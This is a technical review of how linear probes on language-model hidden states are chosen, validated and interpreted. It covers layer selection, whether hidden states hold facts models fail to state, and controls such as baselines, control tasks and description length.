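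With 100 labels, even a fair choice of layer is mostly guesswork. If one probe is right and the other wrong on ten of the 100 texts, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is larger than most of the gains from changing layers in Odonnat and colleagues' study. Comparing two or three layers, such as those at 60%, 80% and 100% of the depth, therefore makes more sense than searching all 32. A researcher who can't spare labels for this can use the final layer if the input includes a task prompt, or a layer at 50% to 75% of the depth if it doesn't.

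Batra and colleagues propose a way to choose the layer without labels. Their Stable Geometry Index gives higher scores to layers whose hidden states spread over many directions, and mildly favours layers about four fifths of the way through. Across 383 comparisons on models like BERT, the chosen layer beat the final layer by 1.2 points on average, while the best possible choice would have gained 3.0. On models that generate text, which they tested only on multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.1 points, so the index isn't yet a useful guide for the models in this report.

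### Combining layers and cutting them off

A probe could avoid the choice of layer by using several at once. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes a probe that first combines the tokens within each layer, then combines the layers with weights it learns from the labels. But the extra weights give the probe more ways to overfit.

So far, experiments give little reason to combine layers when labels are scarce. In Batra and colleagues' tests, a learned mix of all layers had a mean score of 0.683, lower than the final layer's 0.692. The best single layer would have scored 0.715. In Mantha's experiments, using eight layers was no better than using three.

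Probing an earlier layer saves computation and memory, because the model can stop there. A probe on layer 12 of 24 doesn't need the last 12 layers, and deleting them saves about half the computation in the layers. It saves a smaller share of the memory, because the model still needs the table of token vectors. Cutting Qwen 2.5 0.5B to 12 layers reduces it from 0.49 to 0.32 billion parameters. Sawtell and colleagues keep 12 of the 32 layers in Llama Guard 3 8B, which shrinks it more, from 7.5 to 3.1 billion.

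Batra and colleagues used their index to choose layers in models like BERT. In 22% of their comparisons, the chosen layer was in the first fifth of the network, and these layers scored on average 2.3 points higher than the final layer. They conclude that removing the remaining layers would reduce both computation and parameters fivefold. This overestimates the reduction in parameters for small models, since Qwen still has 43% of its parameters with only five of its 24 layers.

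Cutting off layers makes sense only for a model used solely for classification, because a chatbot needs all its layers to write an answer. The shortened model also can't predict the next token in the normal way, so the user can't easily compare the probe's answer with the model's own.

### Why the best layer isn't where a property is stored

The best layer in a sweep is the one where a given probe, trained on a given number of labels, predicts the property most accurately. On prompt injection, Qwen's layer 12 would look special with 55 examples, but with a full training set it would differ from the final layer by one point. A different prompt or choice of token could also change which layer is best.

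Looking only at the peak can also obscure how widely the information is spread. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so much of what one layer contains carries over to the next. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) therefore reports the peak along with the first layer where accuracy reaches 60% and the share of layers that reach this level. A property that can be decoded from nearly every layer has no obvious single location, even if one layer scores slightly higher.

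Wang and colleagues tested how widely information about grammar is spread across layers. They joined the hidden states of all layers into one list and trained probes on small parts of it. A probe still worked well with 0.01% of the entries, or about ten numbers, if the lasso had chosen them. Even probes trained on randomly selected entries did better than guessing. Some entries are more useful than others, but the information isn't confined to one layer.

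Information can also be decodable from one token at an earlier layer than from another. Acharya and colleagues compared probes on the last token of a question with probes on the word the question was about. For predicting the word's last letter, probes on the word itself beat simple features such as word length, and 73% of that advantage was already present before the first layer. In later layers of the largest models, the question's last token became a better source than the word. Probing only the last token across layers would have shown a late peak and missed the earlier information in the word.

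## Do hidden states hold facts the model does not state?

Hidden states can help predict facts that a model gets wrong when asked, but this doesn't prove that the model stores those facts. A probe can often learn from its labels to estimate an uncommon statistic about a place from general information about it. There is more direct evidence that models store facts they don't state for a few kinds of simple fact, such as who wrote a book.

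In text classification, the text contains the evidence for its label. A film review contains the words that make it favourable, and a probe on the model's hidden state picks up what the model has computed from them. The prompt "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" contains almost no evidence about the answer, so anything a probe can read about the county's population must come from the model's weights.

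### Economic statistics from a name

*Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) tested this with 46 statistics about regions and companies. Each prompt, like the one about Orange County, named a statistic, a place or firm, and a year, and stopped where the number should follow. The regional figures date from 2019 and the company figures from 2022, before the models' training cut-offs in 2023, so the models could have seen the true values.

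The main model was Llama 3 8B. Its own answer was the number it generated after the prompt. The probe was a ridge regression on the last token's hidden state from layer 25 of 32, which did slightly better than the other layers tested. Ridge regression predicts a number instead of a class, so training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights.

Counties in one state tend to be alike, and the prompt names the state, so a probe could do well just by learning each state's average. To prevent this, Buckmann and colleagues never put counties from the same state in both the training and the test set. They separated the other regions in a similar way, such as by country in the EU data, but had no such grouping for firms.

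Rank correlation compares the order of a method's predictions with the order of the true values. It is 1 if the two orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives both methods' mean rank correlation for each dataset when the probe trains on 80% of the data.

| Dataset | Places or firms | Statistics | Model's own answer | Probe | Statistics on which the probe is ahead |
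|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US counties | 3,142 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 7 |
| US listed firms | 1,986 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 8 |
| German districts | 401 | 13 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 13 |
| UK districts | 374 | 8 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 6 |
| EU regions | 244 | 7 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 5 |

The probe is ahead on 39 of the 46 statistics, behind on six and level on one. Its lead depends mainly on how common the statistic is.

| Statistic | Model's own answer | Probe |
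|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate, EU regions | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Total assets, US firms | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Income per person, US counties | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days late, US counties | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Government employees per 1,000 people, German districts | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.03 | 0.69 |
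| Burglaries per 100,000 people, EU regions | −0.43 | 0.55 |

The model often writes a county's exact population, especially for large counties, while the probe never predicts it exactly. For most other county statistics, the model's answers cluster on a few values. It gave the same number of hospital beds for every German district.

The probe's lead extends to other models. Buckmann and colleagues repeated the test on the US counties and firms with models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, this time using each model's last layer. For the 8B and 70B models, the probe's rank correlation was on average 0.16 higher than that of the models' own answers, and the lead was larger for the two smaller models. The 70B comparison probably understates the probe's lead, because the hidden states came from a heavily compressed copy of the model while the written answers came from the full model.

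The higher rank correlation also means that the probe must be ordering the places better, not just correcting the scale of the model's answers. If those answers were all twice the true value, a probe trained on labels could learn to halve them, but halving would leave the order unchanged and so wouldn't improve the rank correlation.

### Fewer labels, or more reasoning

Training on 80% of the data requires labels for more than 2,000 counties, and someone with that many figures may have little use for estimates of the rest. But the probe often needs far fewer. With 25 labelled examples, it was already ahead on most statistics, by 5 points on average, and its accuracy often stopped improving after a few more.

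Letting a model reason before it answers is another way to get better estimates. Buckmann and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B, a version of the same model trained to reason at length, on 500 places or firms for each statistic. When the question was about late mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, QwQ's reasoning covered the national average, the county's economic problems and the possible effects of Hurricane Sandy.

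Reasoning helped a lot on the three county statistics where Qwen's direct answers were worst, but it did not consistently improve answers overall. A probe on Qwen 2.5 did better than both models' answers on most statistics. The probe needed only the hidden state of the prompt, whereas QwQ wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer. QwQ dates from early 2025, and newer reasoning models might do better.

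### Estimates without labels for the target

If hidden states contained every statistic in the same format, a probe trained on some statistics could predict a new one. Buckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network on all the statistics in a dataset except one and tested it on the one left out. It usually did worse than the language model's own answers, and so did a linear version. Probes trained on UK and EU unemployment to predict US unemployment also did worse on average, sometimes by a wide margin.

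The approach that worked was to add the model's own written answers for the missing statistic to the training data and treat them as correct labels. The network's estimates were then better than those answers for almost every statistic, by 7.2 points on average.

A network trained on a model's wrong answers can be more accurate than those answers. Suppose the model's guesses about late mortgages are too high for some poor counties and too low for others, but higher on average for poor counties than for rich ones. A network trained on all the guesses can learn this general pattern, while many of the individual errors cancel out. It can't correct an error that all the guesses share.

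The training data also included the true values of the other statistics for the same places. If a county's true income and rent help predict its late mortgages, some of the 7.2 points may come from those figures rather than from Llama. Leaving the test places out of all the training data would show how much.

### Stored, inferred or badly prompted?

*Revealing economic facts* has the subtitle "LLMs know more than they say". Its results have at least three possible explanations, which imply different things about what a model knows.

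The first explanation is that the model has stored the statistic itself and the probe retrieves it. This fits population best, since a model that writes the exact figure for many counties must have stored those figures in some form. But the probe has no advantage on population. It has one on the uncommon statistics, where nothing shows that the model stored the true values and the probe doesn't reproduce them exactly.

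The second explanation is that the hidden state contains general traits of the place, such as whether it is rural, wealthy or growing, and the probe infers the statistic from these. For example, a model might have no figure for late mortgages in a county, but if its hidden state reflects how poor the county is, a probe can learn from the labels that poor counties have more late mortgages.

Several results favour this account. The probe works on counties in states that contributed no labels, and it still beats the model's own answers within most of the larger states, except on population. So it picks up differences between counties that the state's name does not reveal. For most statistics about firms, a prompt with only the firm's name and the year worked as well as one that also named the statistic. The hidden state from the shorter prompt seems unlikely to hold a separate, ready-made figure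 for each of nine financial measures.

A few broad directions also carry most of the useful information. In the May 2025 version of the paper by Buckmann and colleagues, probes on just five principal components reached 0.65 on late mortgages and 0.61 on businesses per head, compared with 0.71 and 0.68 for probes on the full hidden state. This result is roughly what we would expect if the probe relied on a general description of each county, though the five components needn't correspond to traits a person could name.

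Buckmann and colleagues hid some values in each dataset and filled them in with standard statistical methods. Adding 25 components of the hidden states from name-only prompts consistently made the filled-in values more accurate, and cut the average error on US counties by 14%, so the hidden states must contain information about the places that the other statistics in the dataset do not.

In the second test, a probe trained on figures for whole states predicted figures for counties. It was more accurate than the model's own answers on most statistics, despite having only 51 training examples, but on population it did worse than guessing. If the hidden state held population in one consistent form, the probe should have predicted it for counties too. The probe more likely learned traits that go with a large population among states but not among counties.

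The third explanation is that the model could give a better answer, but the prompt does not elicit it well. Buckmann and colleagues suggest that training meant to stop models from making things up may also discourage educated guesses. QwQ's gains on the three hardest county statistics support this explanation, since reasoning uses only what the model has already learned. Training on the model's own answers also worked, which supports the explanation because those answers must have contained some useful information about the statistic.

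However, simple changes to the prompt did not close the gap. Buckmann and colleagues also tried asking a direct question, giving five examples before the question, and asking the model to think carefully first. On average, none of these did better than the unfinished sentence. With five examples in the prompt, the model gave a usable answer about late mortgages for only 20% of counties.

The second explanation best fits the results for uncommon statistics, and the third fits them in part. For regions, naming the statistic in the prompt improved the probe's estimates. Naming it may lead the model to represent the relevant traits more clearly, or to make a rough estimate that the probe can refine.

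A useful further test would be to probe for a statistic first published after the model's training ended. If the probe predicted this statistic about as well as older ones of the same kind, the probe couldn't be retrieving a stored figure. If it worked only on figures published before the cut-off, that would be evidence that the model had stored them. With either result, the probe may be tracking something correlated with the statistic instead of the statistic itself.

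### Facts that are harder to infer

A book's author or a person's spouse is harder to infer from general traits than a mortgage rate is. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used such facts to test whether models store more than they express. The study asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on who wrote a book, who married whom, which company made a product, and which record label an artist belongs to.

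Their definition of knowledge depends on ranking. For each question, take a set *A* of correct answers (different wordings of the same name) and a set *W* of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method *S* gives each answer *a* to the question *q* a number, and the model's knowledge by that method is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

*K* = (number of pairs with *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *w*)) / (|*A*| × |*W*|)

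where *a* is from *A* and *w* is from *W*. With two correct wordings and three wrong names, there are six pairs. If the method ranks five of them correctly, *K* is 0.83.

By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states gives a clearly higher average *K* than every score based on its output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested three output-based scores. Two used the probability that the model would generate the answer, one with an adjustment for length and one without. For the third, they showed the model the answer and used the probability that it would label the answer true. They computed the internal score with a linear probe on the hidden state of the question and answer together.

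The probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions, which could teach it what the hidden state of a correct answer tends to look like, but not who wrote the books in the test. In the economic study, by contrast, the labels could teach the probe how to estimate the statistic being tested.

The probe gave a higher *K* than all three output scores in every model, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but 14% for Llama 3 8B, the main model in the economic study. The two studies measure different things, but Llama's small gap is another reason to doubt that stored numbers explain most of the probe's advantage on economic statistics.

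To collect candidate answers, Gekhman and colleagues had each model answer every question about 1,000 times. For 56% of questions, every answer was wrong, so they added the correct one by hand. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. In those cases, the model's hidden states apparently distinguish the correct answer from wrong ones once it is in the text, but the model almost never generates it.

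As a result, the model answers fewer questions correctly than it could. Picking the candidate answer with the highest probe score gave 12% more correct answers, in relative terms, than using the model's usual single answer. The gain would have been another 40% if the candidates had always included the correct answers that the probe would rank first.

These results are the best evidence here for facts that a model stores but doesn't state. But the definition requires the probe to beat every possible score based on the outputs, and a better score than these three could shrink the gap. The probe was also trained on labelled examples of right and wrong answers, which the output scores didn't use.

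### When the prompt contains the evidence

When the prompt supplies everything needed to answer, a gap between the probe's result and the model's answer requires a different explanation. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied the kind of requests people send to an AI assistant with access to tools. Each request was labelled by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something, such as a booking. Paying the largest utility bill due this month involves all three, while "Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?" involves none.

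The probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, and the best layer for each label was chosen on separate data. The models answered directly after a prompt with full definitions and four examples. The table shows how often each method got all three labels right on 920 test requests.

| Model | Own answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.5% | 94.8% |
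| Mistral 7B | 54.4% | 92.5% |

Choo and colleagues describe the information as present in the models but not reliably expressed. However, a simple classifier trained on the same 1,600 labels, using only the words and letter sequences of the requests and no language model, got 86.0% right. That is 18 points better than Llama's own answers, so the labels alone could account for most of Llama's 26-point gap.

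The probe's lead over Llama's own answers also depends on the label. The lead was only about 1 point on whether a request changes something. The prompt told Llama to go strictly by the literal verb, so "find a hotel" doesn't count as a change even if the user means to book one. The lead was 18 points on whether a request needs outside information, where the boundary is harder to describe. This suggests that the probe gains partly by learning the labelling conventions from examples, as it did in several of the comparisons with GPT-4.

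The hidden states add some information beyond the wording of a request. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading cues. One, for example, mentions a report called "Current Stock" but already gives the figure it asks for. The probe on Llama got all three labels right on 60% of these requests, compared with 39% for the best of three classifiers that didn't use Llama's hidden states. Both did far worse than on ordinary requests.

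### Evidence that contradicts common sense

The model's answer can also go wrong when the text conflicts with what it learned in training. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested nine models on 80 questions about invented worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. Linear probes on the same models' hidden states were right at least 97% of the time, even though the probes were trained only on questions where the text agreed with common sense.

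As a control, each question was paired with a reversed version that asked whether the effect causes the cause. The probe had to give opposite answers to the two, so a probe that responded only to the topic would get half of them wrong. Classifying along random directions in the hidden states was only 55% to 66% accurate. Probes trained on arbitrary labels, assigned at random to each pair of cause and effect, scored 64% to 69%. Scoring the intermediate hidden states along the model's own label-token directions gave 50% to 58%.

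These controls show that the probe's direction is special, but not that it represents causation. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels partly correlate with the question's format. A probe could do well by detecting which of the two events the question names first, if that order usually matches the right answer. When they reworded the questions in five ways, a probe trained on one wording scored 67% on average on the others, and for some pairs of wordings it did no better than guessing.

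To separate causation from wording, Ding and Zhang built another set of questions that distinguish a direct cause from a shared cause or a mere correlation. On these questions, the probe on Qwen 2.5 14B and the model's own yes-or-no answers were both always right. Ding and Zhang conclude that the gap in accuracy between the probe and the model's answers survives this stricter test, but their own results show no gap.

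The answer format also matters a lot. On the invented-world questions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 26% when asked plainly whether one thing caused the other, and 99% when it had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. So the model can also use the information that the probe reads to answer questions, if they are put in the right format. This is much stronger evidence for a prompting problem than anything in the economic study.

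Ding and Zhang also changed the hidden states directly, with mixed results. In a test on 30 pairs, removing the main direction that separates the reversed pairs almost eliminated the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions. But shifting the hidden state along that direction didn't reliably change the answers. Replacing the whole hidden state near the end of the network with one from a matched common-sense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers. A hidden state that close to the output may already contain the answer to its own question, so we can learn little about the probe's direction from this result.

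### How reporting catches up during training

During training, a model can also start to report information long after a probe can first read it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, followed OLMo 3 32B through training, using saved copies its developers made public. The researchers put the information directly into the hidden states, so it was in neither the text nor the weights.

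The model received nine short numbered sentences, with a vector added to the hidden states of every word in one of them. It was told that a sentence might have been altered internally and asked which one. The model answered with a number from 1 to 9, and a probe on the last token was used to identify the same sentence. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of training | Model's own answer | Probe |
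|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 37.2% |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 11.1% | 98.3% |
| Released base model | 89.6% | 99.1% |

After 8.4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the several trillion in the full run, the probe was almost perfect but the model's answers were still no better than guesses. Its answers later became almost as accurate as the probe's, without any of the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot. The early copy had barely begun to learn how to answer questions, so someone who tested only that copy might have wrongly concluded that the model had information it couldn't express.

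The gap also depends on the layer where the vector is added. In the table, the vector is four times as long as a typical hidden state and is added at the first layer. When the researchers added it at the seventh layer instead, the released model was right 37.7% of the time and the probe 83.1%. They chose the setting in the table because the released model answered best there, so 89.6% is a favourable estimate of its reporting accuracy.

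Even when the network is untrained, the probe finds the altered sentence three times as often as chance, similar to results from probes on other untrained networks. Rubin and colleagues confirmed this in three other random networks, without instructions or a question. If the vector was strong enough, a probe could still detect it 256 tokens after the list of sentences. Attention carries some information forward even if the network has not learned to use it.

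The probe again had an advantage because it had 288 labelled trials for each round of training, while the model saw no examples. The results also don't show that the model's later answers rely on the same features as the probe. But they show that a gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's can arise because the model hasn't yet learned to report something, and that the gap can nearly close while the probe's accuracy hardly changes.

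## Does the probe read the intended property or something correlated with it?

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a probe reads the intended property, because a probe uses anything in the hidden state that predicts its labels. In a sentiment task, that could be the writer's opinion, a few common words, or a difference in style between two sources. Researchers can rule out such alternatives one at a time by comparing the probe with simpler classifiers, or by testing it on texts where the property appears without its usual signs or the signs appear without the property. The few-shot results are good evidence that the classes are easy to read from the hidden states, but there is weaker evidence that probes respond to meaning and not just to words that usually accompany it.

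### A hidden state adds no information

A language model computes its hidden states from the input, so they can't contain more information about a label than the input does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, express this through mutual information:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label *T*, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state *R* is known. With two equally common classes, *H*(*T*) is one bit, so if the hidden state determines the label, the mutual information between them is also one bit.

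The hidden states also lose nothing if no two inputs produce the same one, because each state then identifies its input. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild and conclude that the hidden states contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does. (They ignore rounding.)

In this very broad sense of "information", the words "Orange County, California in 2019" contain the county's population, because only one figure is correct. A probe can show that the information has become easy to read, as in Alain and Bengio's comparison of an image file with the picture.

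Pimentel and colleagues argue that if the aim is to estimate mutual information, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is, and it makes no sense to ask whether the probe found the property or learned the task. They acknowledge that "ease of extraction" needs a proper definition. A linear probe trained on few labels gives a rough definition, by which a property is easy to extract if a flat boundary separates the classes and a few examples are enough to find that boundary.

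They also measured how much more information BERT's hidden states give than the word alone. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, they estimated that BERT gave more in only five of 11 languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%. A high score on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred anything from context.

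### Word counts, untrained models and shuffled labels

The easiest check is to train a classifier on word counts, without a language model. If it is as accurate as the probe, vocabulary alone is enough to classify the texts, and the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary. The probe might still be using the intended property, but testing it on that dataset can't show whether it is.

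The word-count baseline should be trained on every available label, even if the probe gets only a few. With only 50 labelled texts, many of the words in a new text won't have appeared in training, so a word-count classifier does badly. Hidden states tend to be similar for similar words, so a probe trained on texts containing "excellent" may also respond correctly to "superb". The probe could therefore easily beat a word-count classifier trained on the same 50 texts while still relying only on favourable words.

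Running the same probe on an untrained model tests whether the labels and the network's design are enough to produce good scores, and earlier examples showed that these can be surprisingly good. In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) recovered a rough world map from a network with random parameters. The network's input described 4,217 places and included noisy copies of their coordinates, mixed with 490 columns of random numbers. A linear probe on the network's 400 hidden values could estimate the coordinates of places it wasn't trained on.

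The map in the paper, which is subtitled "Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims", is only a partial reply to a study that found similar maps in Llama 2. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that Llama 2's training data very likely included coordinates. But the study gave Llama 2 only place names, so the model had to connect each name with a location, while the untrained network received the coordinates directly. The example does show that random layers can preserve whatever goes into them.

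Shuffling the labels among the training texts shows how well a probe can score by luck. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than guessing on new texts, but the best of many such probes will. A researcher who picks the best of 24 layers should therefore compare that layer's probe with the best of 24 probes trained on shuffled labels.

### Control tasks

Unlike shuffled labels, real labels can contain a pattern that has little to do with the property, and a probe can do well by memorising it. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" a verb because of the word itself, whatever its role in the sentence.

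In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

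The experiments used ELMo, an older model that computes a vector for each word in context. The table shows accuracy (%) for a linear probe and for a neural network with one hidden layer. In the untrained version, ELMo's own word vectors pass through layers with random parameters.

| Hidden states | Linear probe, real tags | Linear probe, random tags | Neural network, real tags | Neural network, random tags |
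|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.3 | 92.8 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 97.0 | 88.2 |

On layer 1, the two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the linear probe's selectivity is 26.0 points and the neural network's is 4.5. The neural network could have reached its accuracy largely by memorising words. Probes on layer 2 are barely more accurate than probes on the untrained layers, but their higher selectivity suggests that they depend less on the word's identity.

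High selectivity is evidence that a probe isn't just memorising words, but the probe could still be using another property that correlates with the intended one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the intended property.

Control accuracy also depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new method scored 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for accuracy on random tags. Hidden states usually make it easy to identify each word, which helps any probe that has to memorise tags.

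In text classification, most texts occur only once, so there are no repeated words to tag, and researchers have to find another pattern that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it recover an answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, and their average AUC was higher by 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

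### Counting the bits

One can measure how hard the probe is to learn instead of restricting it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states of a set of texts, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

She sends the first block without a probe, which takes log₂ *K* bits per label if there are *K* classes. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so good predictions make the message shorter. After each block, they retrain the probe on everything sent so far. If the first block has *t*₁ labels, the description length is

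*t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)

where the sum covers all later labels *y*ᵢ and their hidden states *h*ᵢ.

In the following made-up example, Alice sends 80 labels with two classes. For simplicity, every correct label in a block gets the same probability.

| Labels in the block | Labels already sent | Easy property: probability | Easy property: bits | Hard property: probability | Hard property: bits |
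|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| **Total: 80** | | | **19.2** | | **37.7** |

Both probes predict the last block equally well, but the hard property takes about twice as many bits because its probe needed more labels to predict that well. Without any probe, Alice would need 80 bits.

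Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger neural-network probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without context, the probe was 96.3% accurate on the random tags and 93.7% accurate on the real ones. They also measured description length, the number of bits needed to encode the tags given the model's representations, which was 302,000 for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten versions of the probe, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

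Description length also distinguishes trained layers from untrained ones. In a second set of experiments, accuracy on parts of speech was 97.8% with a trained layer and 95.7% with a random one, and the description lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits. The gap looks smaller in accuracy than in description length partly because of the choice of scale. The error rate is almost twice as high with the random layer, at 4.3% compared with 2.2%.

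### What few-shot accuracy measures

A learning curve contains nearly the same information as a description length. If the curve plots the average number of bits needed to encode each new label against the number of training labels, the area under it is the description length. Buckmann and Hill's curves plot accuracy instead, but a probe that learns from few labels also does better by that measure.

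With 100 labels, the probe on Llama 2 7B does equally well on film reviews and YouTube spam, but with ten it is right 85% of the time on the reviews and only 69% on spam. After a task prompt, a review's sentiment is evidently easier to read from the last hidden state than whether a comment is spam, a difference that doesn't show up in the results at 100 labels.

Accuracy and description length can disagree because accuracy counts every mistake equally, while a confident mistake adds many more bits to the description length than one made with little confidence. A weakly penalised probe may make some of its mistakes very confidently, which would increase its description length without lowering its accuracy.

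Few-shot success is better evidence that a property is accessible in the hidden states than high accuracy with unlimited labels. Hewitt and Liang note that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from hidden states that preserve the input. Even their linear probe learned 71% of the random tags, but it trained on almost 40,000 sentences. A probe trained on a few dozen labels has little opportunity to memorise in this way.

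A total number of bits still depends on the size of the dataset, so one layer may rank higher with 50 labels and another with 5,000. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes setting a target quality for the predictor and measuring how much data it takes to reach it. Buckmann and Hill's count of the labels a probe needs to overtake GPT-4 is an informal version of this.

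Neither measure shows which property is easy to read. If harmful and harmless texts come from different collections, as in the content-safety data discussed earlier, the style of each collection may be easiest to learn. A probe would then need very few labels and have a short description length because it detects style rather than harmfulness.

### Changing the dataset

Testing a probe on data from another source can expose such shortcuts, because a cue specific to one collection should stop working. Wang and colleagues trained grammar probes on English sentences with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, then tested them on sentences in other languages. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe's AUC was 0.83 in Swedish and 0.67 in Chinese, compared with 0.66 and 0.58 when using the probability the model assigns to a sentence. A probe that had only learned which English words go together would have been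 little use in Chinese.

Scrambling a sentence makes it less sensible as well as less grammatical, so the probe might have learned to detect nonsense. But on pairs of grammatical sentences that differ only in plausibility, the probe did substantially worse than the model's probabilities, although it had done better on grammar. Plausibility therefore probably doesn't explain the probe's success on grammar.

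A failure on new data is harder to interpret. The probe may have relied on a shortcut, but the second dataset may also define the property differently or contain texts unlike any in the first.

### Inflation in prices and in birds

Altmeyer and colleagues trained linear probes to predict inflation and interest rates from the hidden states of a RoBERTa model that other researchers had fine-tuned to label Federal Reserve statements as hawkish, dovish or neutral. The predictions improved towards the later layers, which could suggest that the model had learned something about the economy. However, the probes were not significantly better than a simple forecast from each series' own past values. The researchers also used invented sentences to test a probe on this model.

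They then gave the inflation probe ten sentences about rising prices, ten about falling prices, ten about growing numbers of hawks (such as "The number of hawks is at all-time highs") and ten about dwindling numbers of doves. The probe typically predicted higher inflation for rising prices than for random noise, and lower inflation for falling prices. The pattern was similar but weaker for the birds, with higher predictions for hawks and lower ones for doves.

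The probe therefore responds to something other than consumer prices. It may rely on phrases such as "all-time highs", or on the words "hawk" and "dove", which are close to the labels the model was trained to give. The test can't separate these possibilities, because only hawks increased in number and only doves declined.

The size of the effect is also doubtful. Altmeyer and colleagues wrote half of the sentences and chose the other half from a ChatGPT-generated list that they had sorted by the probe's predictions. This selection probably favoured sentences that produced the expected result.

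The result is stronger evidence about the probe than about the model, though they take it as evidence that the model lacks economic understanding. All the probe's training texts came from a central bank, so training never penalised it for responding to birds. The model's hidden states might distinguish birds from prices along a direction that the probe did not need for its training task. Adding bird sentences to the training set would show whether a linear probe can separate the two.

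### Comparing a probe with the question alone

Many studies train probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, and report accuracies of 80% to 90%. Such a probe might detect something like the model's own uncertainty, or only the difficulty of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared the two explanations using 784 factual questions. Confabulation here means a confident wrong answer, as opposed to a refusal.

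The probes used the last hidden state before the answer. The rival classifiers were given only the question. One used its words, and others used features such as its length, any year it mentioned, its subject area and how obscure it was. The table gives accuracy (%) for the Qwen3 1.7B probes and the best rival on each task.

| What the classifier predicts | Always the more common label | Best classifier on the question | Probe | Probe's lead (points) |
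|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 2.4 |
| Correct answer, obscure older facts | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or confabulation | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | 7.4 |
| Refusal or confabulation, recent events only | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | 9.6 |

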